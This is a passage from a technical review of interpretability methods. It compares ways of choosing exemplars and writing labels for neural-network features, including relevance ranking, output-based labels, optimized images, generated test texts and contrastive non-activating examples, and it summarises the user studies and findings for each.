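Ranking examples by their relevance to the output can make a feature easier to understand. The most relevant images for one channel in VGG-16 showed all sorts of objects. Achtibat and colleagues then ranked images separately for the three classes to which the channel contributed most: strawberries, ambulances and hens. These images showed red berries, red stripes and the red flesh on hens' heads, which makes it clear that the channel responds to red.

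The choice of class can also reverse the sign of a feature's relevance. Another group of VGG-16 channels responds to buttons and keys, with partly similar activation maps. When the researchers computed relevance to the "remote control" output, the channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. These signs were almost reversed when they computed relevance to the "laptop" output on pictures of laptops. Someone looking only at the activations might have thought the channels were redundant, but the network uses the differences between them to tell the two classes apart.

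Relevance Maximization keeps the examples with the highest scores, so they show only cases in which a feature supports the chosen class. A picture in which the keyboard channel counts against "remote control" ranks at the bottom for that class. To find such pictures, a researcher would have to look at the lowest scores too.

### White strokes or written characters

Achtibat and colleagues used relevance to uncover a shortcut that a version of VGG-16 had learned. They computed which pixels in a photograph of a safe had contributed to the network's answer. Many lay in a horizontal band across the middle, where the photograph had a watermark. The researchers then found the channels with the most relevance in that band. These channels seemed to respond to white strokes when the researchers ranked exemplars by activation, but ranking by relevance produced exemplars that showed written characters.

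The images that most strongly activate one of these channels, number 361, include spider webs and animals' whiskers, while the most relevant images mostly contain writing. The researchers looked for other classes in which the channel had high relevance, and found similar watermarks on pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. The network was using the faint white lettering as evidence for all these classes. The channel also had high relevance for pumas and spider webs, where it instead helps the network recognize whiskers and webs.

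Both labels therefore have some truth to them. "Thin white lines" covers all these uses, but it would not lead anyone to suspect watermarks. "Written characters" does suggest the shortcut. Because it leaves out the whiskers and webs, though, a researcher who believed that label might remove the channel to eliminate the shortcut, and could make the network worse at recognizing pumas.

The case also shows that a feature can be relevant without being decisive. When the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark, one after another, they concluded that the channels had helped the network recognize the safe but that it could do so without them.

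### How far the two rankings differ

Achtibat and colleagues describe several other channels for which the rankings suggest different labels:

| Channel | Strongest activations | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, channel 350 | Brightly colored cars, bananas, artichokes | Alligators, crocodiles, limousines |
| VGG-16, channel 265 | Vehicles such as vans | Thin lines, as in electric masts and ship ropes |
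| VGG-16, channel 245 | Dogs with bright fur | Keys of pianos and xylophones |
| Bird classifier, channel 55 | Green | Yellow |

The image that activates channel 350 most strongly shows an ambulance. On that image, the channel ranks 27th in its layer by relevance and accounts for 0.8% of the layer's total relevance. On the image where the channel is most relevant, which shows an alligator, it ranks second and accounts for 5.1%. The network seems to use the channel mainly to detect the coarse texture of reptile skin, which bananas and artichokes also have.

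Channel 55 of the bird classifier is a useful check because it is in the first layer, where researchers can tell directly from the weights which colors activate a channel. Its weights show that green increases its activation and blue decreases it, so it responds strongly to yellow as well as green. Another channel in the same layer is also activated by green but is suppressed by red, so it responds weakly to yellow. Ranking by relevance reveals this difference, which ranking by activation hides by giving both channels green examples. But "yellow" is still an incomplete label for channel 55, since green activates it even more.

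Such differences appear to be common. Across VGG-16, the two rankings shared less than 30% of their top images on average. In early layers, however, a small overlap doesn't prove a difference in meaning. If almost every photograph contains red stripes, for example, the two rankings can pick entirely different photographs that all show them.

Rankings by relevance also changed less when the researchers switched between the sum and the maximum. For the two VGG-16 channels described earlier, where these rules had disagreed, ranking by relevance selected maritime scenes and ties under either rule. This stability is useful, but it doesn't prove that the exemplars are right. Achtibat and colleagues judged the activation-based exemplars misleading partly because they did not match the classes to which the channel was most relevant. Judging exemplars by relevance will favor those chosen by relevance.

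### What the user study tested

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help non-experts. They trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations of a classifier's predictions on pictures with the border and had to decide whether the border had affected each prediction.

The researchers recruited 25 people for each of five explanation methods. One group saw heatmaps of where in the picture each of several channels mattered, along with each channel's most relevant examples. The other four groups saw a single heatmap of the whole prediction, each made with a different established method.

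| Explanation | Correctly said the border mattered | Correctly said it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Channel heatmaps with relevant exemplars | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap (second best) | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients heatmap (worst) | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns, so participants who saw exemplars did much better than the others, but they rated their explanations the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps reported the most confidence, though they did little better than chance.

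This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show much about how to choose exemplars. No group saw the channel heatmaps with max-activating exemplars, so the advantage could have come from the separate heatmaps or from having any exemplars at all.

### What relevance can miss

Relevance can also misrepresent what a feature does. In the photograph of the striped van, the metal feature has a relevance of 0 because the tiger neuron is off. But the metal feature keeps that neuron off, and without it the tiger score would rise from 0 to 10. Relevance Maximization would never choose the van as an exemplar for the metal feature, even though the feature has its largest effect there. Features that work by blocking others are therefore hard to label from relevance alone.

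Relevance Maximization shares a limitation with max-activating exemplars. The inputs on which the model used a feature most may not show how it typically uses that feature.

### Labels from effects on the output

With language models, researchers can look for a feature's effects without ranking exemplars by relevance. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence for a label:

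- **Activating inputs.** The explainer sees texts that activate the feature, mostly those with the highest activations.
- **Vocabulary projection.** The researchers multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every possible next token. The explainer sees the 50 tokens that the feature promotes most and the 50 that it suppresses most.
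- **Token change.** The researchers run the model on 32 random snippets of text, with and without the feature held at a high value. The explainer sees the tokens whose scores changed most.

The researchers applied these methods to about 12,000 SAE features and neurons in four language models and tested every label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and five that should not. A label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers held the feature at a high value while the model wrote, then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

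Labels written from activating inputs did better on the input test than labels from either kind of output evidence, and worse on the output test. The gaps were often large, sometimes 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three sources generally gave the best results on both tests. However, for Llama neurons, a more elaborate method did slightly better than the combinations on the input test. It writes several labels from activating inputs and keeps the one that best predicts the activations.

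One of the features activates mostly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. A label based on either fact alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared input-based and output-based labels for 100 SAE features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different parts of the feature's role, as in the "war" example, and for another 23, the output-based label was a more general version of the input-based label. The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear connection.

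The tests are not very strict. A label can pass the input test even if only one of the five sentences activates the feature, so passing is weak evidence of recall or precision. The output test is harder. Even the best labels passed it only about 66% of the time for features in the model's main stream of activations and 45% to 50% of the time for features in its MLP layers, where the neurons are. Both kinds of output evidence consist of tokens, so they may not reveal features that are hard to express in words, such as one that tracks a token's position.

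These results support a distinction between labels that describe what activates a feature and labels that describe how it affects the model's output, and the distinction also applies to images. A label that describes one well can describe the other poorly. Researchers need the first kind of label to monitor a feature and the second to steer with it.

### A feature for "reputation"

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. It activates where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have no simple property in common. The label based on its inputs scored only 0.6 on detection, where chance is 0.5. An explainer could describe these contexts well only by working out when the model is about to mention reputation, which is much harder than noticing which words the feature promotes.

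The researchers therefore developed a test for labels of a feature's effects, called intervention scoring. They collected 40 contexts that activate each feature, eight from each fifth of its activation range, and cut each one off at the first activating token. For ten of the contexts, the explainer saw which next tokens became more likely when the researchers amplified the feature, and wrote a label. On the other 30, the model continued the text with and without the amplification. The scorer then estimated how likely the label was, given each continuation:

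score = average of [log p(label | amplified text) − log p(label | normal text)]

A high score means amplifying the feature makes the text fit the label better. The researchers compared features only at the same strength of amplification, measured by how much the amplification changes the model's predictions. Otherwise, very strong amplification could make the model repeat one word, which would make almost any feature easy to label.

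In the layer with the reputation feature, labels of effects scored slightly higher for features whose input-based labels had low fuzzing scores. Some features that seem uninterpretable may therefore just need a different kind of label. The relationship was weak, though, and the researchers found little correlation in early layers or in layer 41. The method also still depends on the choice of exemplars, because its contexts come from a sample of activating inputs and a feature could have other effects in contexts the sample leaves out.

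### Relevance in current tools

Researchers still usually pick exemplars by activation rather than relevance. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses the images with the highest activations, even though four of its authors also worked on Relevance Maximization. It uses relevance to crop these images to the parts that matter and to find which neurons contributed to a particular prediction. The researchers had no version of their relevance method for vision transformers, so they used enlarged activation maps as an approximation.

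Relevance matters more in circuit tracing, where researchers try to find the features that led a language model to a particular output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *ADAG* that max-activating exemplars and lists of promoted tokens both focus on the token where a feature fires. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a typical neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect words much later in the text. In the first layer, the neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position more than half the time.

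The tool ADAG starts from the model's five most likely next tokens and uses a form of relevance propagation to find the neurons that contributed to them. It then calculates how much each earlier token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each possible next token. Finally, it groups neurons with similar results and has language models write one label for each group's inputs and another for its outputs.

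For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, ADAG found a group that it labeled "Dallas Texas". Switching this group off lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. This result supports the label and does not depend on the relevance calculation.

Arora and colleagues also compared the language models' labels with a human expert's on eight hand-assembled groups of neurons. They measured how well a language model could use each label to predict the contributions. For inputs, the average correlation was about 0.78 for both sets of labels. For outputs, it was 0.81 for the language model's labels and 0.65 for the expert's, although the language model's labels were each the best of 20 attempts. The expert saw the same data as the language model, so the comparison doesn't show whether max-activating exemplars would have led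 to worse labels.

ADAG's labels also describe what neurons do on a chosen set of prompts. A group labeled "Dallas Texas" from questions about capitals might have another role in a news story. Language models use attention to select which earlier tokens to draw information from, but ADAG's relevance calculation treats these selections as fixed. It therefore underestimates the importance of neurons that mainly affect attention.

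In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a simpler mixture of evidence. They give GPT-5 mini five texts that activate a feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. If a feature is best described by its effect, the label takes the form "say X". They then group the labeled features. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, this produced a group for the intermediate answer, such as Texas. But on arithmetic problems, the labels were too coarse to show the structure earlier research had found. Patel and colleagues note that people who interpret such features use much more than activating texts, including the prompt and the other features active on it.

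## Examples made by optimization or by a language model

Nearly all the exemplars in the previous sections came from a corpus, which limits them to what somebody had already photographed or written. Researchers can also make exemplars. For images, they usually use optimization to adjust the pixels until the feature activates strongly. For text, they more often ask a language model to write new examples.

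An optimized image is in effect the top-ranked example from a corpus of all possible images, so it can be even less typical than the top examples from a very large real corpus.

### Turning noise into a picture

Researchers can calculate how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower a feature's activation. These numbers form the gradient. Gradient ascent starts from random noise and repeats one step many times:

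new image = old image + step size × gradient

Researchers can optimize an example to raise a channel's activation at one position or across the whole map. This resembles the choice between ranking photographs by their maximum activation and ranking them by the sum of their activations.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues explain that this procedure fails without restrictions on the image, producing mostly fine-grained, meaningless noise that activates the feature strongly but never occurs in real pictures. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which optimized images for directions representing concepts such as "boat" and "horse", reports that the unrestricted procedure still often produces such patterns.

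Researchers therefore add constraints. Some penalize differences between neighboring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages sharp edges. Others shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so only patterns that survive these changes can build up. A stronger constraint limits the search to images that a separate generative model can produce. This gives the most realistic images, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generative model.

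Researchers optimize images because it is hard to tell from photographs what activates a feature and what merely accompanies it. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so a channel that responds only to the eyes and a channel that responds to the whole face can have similar top photographs. If the eyes are enough to activate the channel, an optimized image need not include a face. Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in how strongly to constrain the optimization. Weak constraints avoid misleading correlations but produce images unlike anything the network normally processes. Strengthening the constraints makes the images more realistic but brings the correlations back.

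An optimized image can also be too narrow. For one neuron, the first image showed a pair of eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur texture. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar color and texture. But the reward for variety can add irrelevant details, and the researchers warn that eyes sometimes appear only because of it.

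Optimization can reveal a meaning that a small set of photographs doesn't show, as with the spiders that Ju and colleagues found. But it shows little about moderate activations. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus is better for this because it includes examples from the whole activation range.

### A noise detector whose best image is a gray square

Leavitt and Morcos cite an example from the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to images of random noise, like the static on an old television. Optimizing an image to activate this neuron may produce a plain gray square.

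An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that in noise images each number varies randomly around mid-gray with a standard deviation of 1, and that a neuron's activation falls as an image gets farther from plain gray. The squared distance of a noise image from gray is the sum of 150,528 squared deviations that average 1, so the distance is about √150,528, or 388. With so many deviations, the sum hardly varies, so nearly every noise image is about this far from gray.

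If ordinary photographs have twice as much contrast as the noise images, they are about 776 away from the gray square. The neuron's top exemplars in a corpus of photographs and noise images will therefore all be noise. Gradient ascent instead reduces the distance to 0, which gives the gray square.

The gray square activates this neuron more than any noise image does, but it isn't typical of the inputs that activate the neuron in practice. A researcher who saw only the square would not guess that the neuron responds to noise.

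### Photographs helped people more

For years, researchers judged optimized images mainly by looking at them. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured whether these images help people predict what a network will do. They used the optimization method of Olah and colleagues on channels of Inception V1, an image classifier from 2014.

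In each trial, a participant saw nine example images that strongly activated a channel and nine that had the opposite effect. Between them were two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom. The participant had to pick the one that strongly activated the channel, so guessing would succeed half the time. The examples were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others.

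The first experiment had ten participants. The second had 23 and also tested what happens when people see nothing but one strongly activating exemplar.

| Exemplars shown | Natural | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Nine high and nine low, first experiment | 92% | 82% |
| Nine high and nine low, second experiment | 91% | 72% |
| One high, second experiment | 73% | 64% |

Participants who saw no exemplars did little better than chance, so the synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and felt more confident. Experience with image networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing channels whose optimized images looked easy to interpret.

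The comparison may seem unfair to optimized images, since the photographs used as examples resemble the photographs in the test. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain how networks respond to natural images. This is a good answer for anyone who wants a label for ordinary inputs, but it doesn't settle whether optimized images are better at separating what activates a feature from what merely appears alongside it, because participants could often use either to recognize the right photograph.

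### A test of what causes an activation

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could predict how covering part of a photograph affects a channel's activation. They took a photograph that strongly activated the channel and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. They placed one patch where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. Someone who knows that a channel responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

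People who saw synthetic exemplars were right about 67% of the time, and those who saw natural exemplars (photographs) or a mixture did about equally well. People who saw no exemplars were still right 60% of the time, perhaps by assuming that a patch over the main object matters most. Synthetic and natural exemplars therefore each added about seven percentage points.

The promised advantage did not appear, but the task may have limited how large any advantage could be. Another group saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. This should have made the cause much easier to find, but the group did no better than the others. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored in the same range as the other participants.

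### More networks and harder photographs

Later studies tested whether these results were specific to Inception V1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first task with nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. Natural exemplars were more helpful than synthetic images in every network for which the researchers made synthetic images. Synthetic images were much more useful for a network trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input than for the ordinary version, but natural exemplars were still far better.

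For two of the networks, the researchers also made the task slightly harder by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a feature's activations instead of the extreme ends of its range. Accuracy fell sharply with natural exemplars and came close to chance with synthetic ones, even though a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the feature more strongly than 99% of photographs do. People therefore learn little about most of a feature's range from either kind of exemplar, and they learn less from synthetic ones.

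A more recent result casts doubt on the absolute scores. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the task with photographs but replaced the strongly activating exemplars with ones from the middle of the activation ranking, which should contain almost no useful information. Participants still scored 60.0% for the classifier ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. They could rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating exemplars without knowing what the feature responds to.

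This is a good reason not to read 92% as the share of channels that people understood, but it probably doesn't reverse the comparison between photographs and synthetic images. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating exemplar, participants couldn't use weakly activating ones to eliminate an answer, and photographs still did better by nine points.

In their own test, Colin and colleagues avoid this problem by asking people to click where a feature activates in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in words. They show an optimized image together with nine photographs and maps of the active areas, so their results don't isolate the effect of the optimized image. People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, but they located its features least accurately of the six networks tested.

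### A neuron for feathers that shows a donut

An optimized image can also be completely misleading. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed this by altering Inception V1, which has one neuron for feathers and another for donuts. They trained a small detector, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image at any stage of optimization. With a very large constant k, they then built a new neuron:

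A = max(0, donut − k × E) + max(0, feather − k × (1 − E))

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large subtraction turns off the donut term and A equals the feather neuron's activation. During optimization, E is 0 and A equals the donut neuron's activation. A researcher who looks at top photographs will see feathers, and one who optimizes an image will get a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues rebuilt the entire last layer this way, and the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, which needs no detector, they made all 512 channels in a layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical optimized images without changing the network's accuracy. This works because optimized images usually activate a feature far more than any photograph does, so extra parts of the network can stay at zero on every photograph and take over only at these extreme levels.

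Nobody expects ordinary training to produce a donut switch, so the immediate danger is to an auditor who relies on optimized images to examine a network somebody else built. But the researchers also looked for a milder form of the problem in an unaltered network. If an optimized picture for the class "cat" contains what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same features across the network's layers as photographs of cats do.

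They measured the similarity between optimized images and photographs of the same class in each layer of Inception V1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the early layers, the low similarity could just reflect unusual colors and textures, but the middle layers should already respond to parts of objects. Much of what activates the class neuron in an optimized image therefore seems to differ from what activates it in a photograph. The test covers one optimization method and only the neurons for whole classes, so it doesn't show how large the difference is for features inside the network.

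Geirhos and colleagues also ask what anyone could deduce from a perfect optimization. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which inputs give a feature its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For a new input, the researcher can always guess the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range:

largest error = (highest activation − lowest activation) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of using those two inputs can guarantee anything better. For any feature, another has the same highest and lowest points but very different values elsewhere. For example, a feature that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 could stay near 0 until the very end or jump to nearly 1 at the start.

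The proof concerns what can be guaranteed, not what typically happens. It doesn't favor photographs, because the twenty photographs that activate a feature most don't determine the rest of an unrestricted function either. In practice, researchers assume that a feature treats similar inputs similarly, which is easier to defend when the examples resemble the inputs they care about. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimized images to explore and form hypotheses, but not to confirm them.

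### Making optimized images more like photographs

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) try to reduce this mismatch in *VITAL*. They adjust an image until its activations in earlier layers are similar to those of natural reference images, such as patches of photographs that strongly activate a neuron. They no longer look for the highest possible activation.

The adjustment compares whole distributions. For each channel, the procedure sorts the activations from the new image and from the references by size, pairs them by rank, and reduces the squared differences between the pairs. This discourages patterns that repeat all over the image, because they would produce too many high activations. For neurons inside the network, the researchers also weight each activation by its relevance to the target neuron. Otherwise, an image for a bird's beak might include grass just because birds often stand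 on it.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than those from MACO, a leading earlier method. The image-text model CLIP correctly identified the intended class for 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study, 58 people also rated VITAL's images higher than those from other methods and described them more accurately.

But VITAL makes its images realistic by relying on natural exemplars, so a meaning missing from the reference patches will probably be missing from the new image. In one part of the study, participants rated how well the optimized images matched the photographs that activate a neuron. A high rating means that the optimized image resembles exemplars the researcher already has. The main study compared optimization methods with each other and did not test whether VITAL's images help people predict activations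 better than those exemplars would.

Natural and optimized images sometimes agree without this help. *Probing the Probes* optimized images for six concept directions, applying random shifts and similar changes at each step, and the results showed much the same patterns as the photographs closest to those directions. The comparison was small and judged by eye, but agreement between two such different sources makes a label more credible than either source alone. When they disagree, as with feathers and donuts, a researcher who wants to know how the feature behaves on photographs should rely on the photographs.

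### Why text is harder to optimize

Gradient ascent works on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text is made of discrete tokens. If researchers move the vector for "cat" a little way along the gradient, the result is usually a vector that belongs to no token.

One solution is to use the gradient only to suggest replacements. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token changes, which is a lot to try at every step. The gradient gives a rough estimate of which changes would raise the activation most. Researchers run the model on some of these, keep the best and repeat. The resulting text often looks like random fragments, the equivalent of the noise in images optimized without constraints.

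Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar addressed this in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (2024) by also rewarding text that the model finds likely. Their method looks for prompts with a high value of

activation − λ × average surprise per token

where surprise is high for tokens that the model considers improbable, and λ sets how much fluency matters. The method keeps the best prompts for several values of λ, from nearly meaningless strings with very high activations to more natural sentences with lower ones. A researcher can see how the text changes along the way. As with images, though, somebody has to decide how natural is natural enough, and the strings with the highest activations may be the least useful for writing a label.

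### Examples written to test a label

A language model can write fluent text without optimization. Researchers mostly use this to test feature labels. Given the label "mentions of watermelons", a language model writes sentences about watermelons, and the researchers check whether the feature activates on them. This helps when the subject is rare, because finding enough suitable sentences in a corpus would be slow.

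*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) used newly generated text in this way in its strict test of GPT-4's labels. EleutherAI later applied the idea to SAE features. In *CoSy* (2024), Kopf, Bommer and colleagues do something similar for image networks. They use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from a label, then compare the feature's activations on those pictures with its activations on control images. The tests of PRISM and of output-centric labels described earlier follow the same pattern.

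These tests measure a label's precision but not its recall. If the "pets" neuron from the first section had the label "animal", a generator would also draw bears and flamingos, which would expose the label as too broad. If the label were "dog", every picture would activate the neuron, and the test would not reveal that cats activate it too.

The generator can also fail to follow the label. A text-to-image model may draw saxophones badly, which gives a correct label a low score. It may also put every saxophone in a jazz club, in which case the label "saxophone" can get a high score even though the feature responds to the club.

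An agent can deal with some of these problems by running several rounds of experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, which combines a language model with tools for finding a neuron's top images, generating and editing pictures, and measuring activations. If the top images all show dogs in snow, such an agent can request pictures of a dog on a carpet and of snow without a dog, then revise the label. Like optimized images, these tests are meant to separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it, but they use pictures that look much more like normal inputs. Their success depends on which alternatives the agent tests, and it may not look for a second meaning if the first images contain no hint of one.

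### Features that miss texts like their exemplars

A feature may fail to activate on text written to fit its label because the label describes the exemplars badly, or because the feature activates on only some of the texts that share the exemplars' pattern. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these cases by leaving out the label.

One study collected 15 short excerpts for each SAE feature from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the highest activations, and the other five were a random sample weighted toward stronger activations. Each excerpt included ten tokens on either side of the activating one. GPT-4.1 mini read all 15 and wrote ten new texts with the same properties. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it.

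In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the language model an automatically written label for the feature. This made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general and left out details that the exemplars contained.

The main analysis used an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features tested had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (about 2%) on at most a fifth.

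Chance explains few of these cases. If every feature responded to 85% of such texts, about 1% of the features, or 13 out of 1,347, would fail to respond to five or more of ten texts. Almost none would fail to respond to eight or more.

### Were the new texts good enough?

The result depends on whether the new texts resembled the exemplars. Tian and colleagues checked this in 102 cases, again using features with high label scores. Annotators, some of them members of the team, saw several exemplars and one further text without knowing where the further text came from. They rated it as indistinguishable from the exemplars, closely related, weakly related or unrelated.

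| Source of the further text | Number | Rated |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% indistinguishable |
| Real text that activated this feature | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

Only one of the 62 texts that failed to activate the feature seemed unrelated to the exemplars, so people saw almost the same resemblance in these texts as in the ones that did activate it. This is strong evidence that GPT-4.1 mini had not simply misunderstood the pattern.

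If a feature that seems to represent watermelons fails to activate on some texts about them, that doesn't prove the feature is defective, because it may respond to something more specific that people failed to notice. Perhaps it activates on watermelons only after a number, and most of the exemplars happened to contain one. Either way, anyone who reads the exemplars and labels the feature "watermelons" will expect it to activate on texts where it doesn't.

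The new texts were also slightly less varied than real ones. Two texts written for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens 27.9% of the time, compared with 18.0% for two real exemplars. Long copied passages were rare. But ten texts from one language model may leave out unusual ways of expressing a pattern, and a feature that misses those would seem more reliable than it is.

### Sensitivity is close to precision

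The word "sensitivity" is confusing here because statisticians use it as another name for recall. Tian and colleagues treat the feature as a detector and measure the share of texts fitting the label that activate it. The same share is the label's precision when the label is used to predict whether the feature activates. For example, if a feature activates on only half of all harmful requests, the label "harmful requests" has low precision.

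The two measures differ because the new texts come from the exemplars rather than a label. Sensitivity estimates the precision of an ideal label, one that describes exactly what people can see the exemplars share. It does not measure recall, because it does not test whether the feature also activates on other kinds of text.

A feature can have a high label score and low sensitivity partly because many label tests use random texts as their silent examples. A random text almost never mentions watermelons, so a test of a watermelon feature rarely includes a mention that the feature misses. In the study, label scores and sensitivity were only weakly correlated (0.24).

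The 6% figure applies to only 2,061 of the 10,000 features Tian and colleagues began with. They excluded features with fewer than 15 activating excerpts in the sample, as well as those that often stopped activating when the researchers cut their own exemplars short. Without the second rule, a feature could fail the test just for lack of context. But the remaining features are more common and probably simpler, so the result can't be applied to rare features or to those that depend on a long passage.

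Wider SAEs also had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 with about a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000. The decline also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. One possible cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one does. A feature for mathematics might not activate on algebra once the SAE has a separate feature for algebra, since training rewards the SAE for using fewer features at a time. The label "mathematics" would then have an exception that researchers could not find by looking at the feature's activating exemplars.

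## Examples on which the feature stays silent

Examples that activate a feature cannot show where a label stops applying. Suppose the ten photographs that most activate a feature all show a dog on grass. The labels "dogs", "animals", "photographs with grass" and "dogs on grass" fit all ten equally well, and ten more such photographs would not help anyone choose among them.

A photograph that leaves the feature silent can help, because it counts against every label that fits it:

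| If this photograph leaves the feature silent | It counts against |
|---|---|
| Cat on a lawn | "animals", "photographs with grass" |
| Empty meadow | "photographs with grass" |
| Dog on a sofa | "dogs", "animals" |
| Office desk | None of the four |

If the feature responds to dogs, a photograph of a cat on a lawn will not activate it, so the descriptions "animals" and "photographs with grass" are too broad. A photograph of a dog on a sofa will activate it, which shows that "dogs on grass" is too narrow.

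Most inputs on which a feature stays silent are unrelated to what it responds to, so a random sample of them rarely tests a proposed label. Suppose a text feature responds to watermelons and a researcher is considering the label "fruit". A silent text that mentions another fruit would be evidence that the label is too broad. If one silent text in 1,000 mentions another fruit, ten random silent texts have about a 1% chance of including one, and the researcher would need about 700 for an even chance.

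Random inputs on which a feature stays silent can still rule out extremely broad labels. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, one explainer described a food feature in terms of prepositions, articles and words for possession. Nearly every English text contains such words, so almost any text on which the feature stayed silent would have counted against that label.

### Silent examples in labeling prompts

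Many researchers now prompt the labeling model with examples that don't activate the feature as well as examples that do. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use SAE features to compare large collections of text. When they relabel a feature, they give a language model ten random documents that activate it, with the active tokens marked, and ten random documents that don't. They ask the model for the most specific and concise property that the first ten share and the others lack.

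*The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) describes a similar prompt with equal numbers of activating and silent texts. An earlier prompt, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), has the explainer list what the strongest examples have in common and then cross out anything that also appears in the silent ones.

Random silent texts are more useful when the corpus is narrow. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) studies collections such as speeches from the US Congress. It takes the silent examples from the same collection and forbids generic labels that also fit them. Every silent example is a speech in Congress, so the label "political speech" would not distinguish the active examples from the silent ones. The explainer may still be unable to tell a feature for farm subsidies from one for agriculture.

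### Near misses

Researchers can look for near misses instead of drawing silent inputs at random. Near misses resemble the activating exemplars but activate the feature weakly or not at all. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues did this for image networks in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (2023). They matched a feature's top images with captions and scored the words that the captions shared. For one feature, the highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", followed by "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a dog whose coat hangs in cords) and "corded".

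The researchers then looked for images on which this feature was below its average but the network's other features were similar to those for the top images. The captions for these images also contained "white" and "dog", the two highest-scoring words, so the researchers deleted both and kept the other four. The deleted words were true of the top images but did not distinguish them from other pictures of white dogs.

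In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) tested whether near misses improve feature labels. They paired each top-activating image with a near miss, the most similar image that activated the feature less than average. An explainer saw either nine top images or the same nine with their near misses, and proposed three labels per feature. The researchers tested the 200 SAE features with the highest average activation from an image model.

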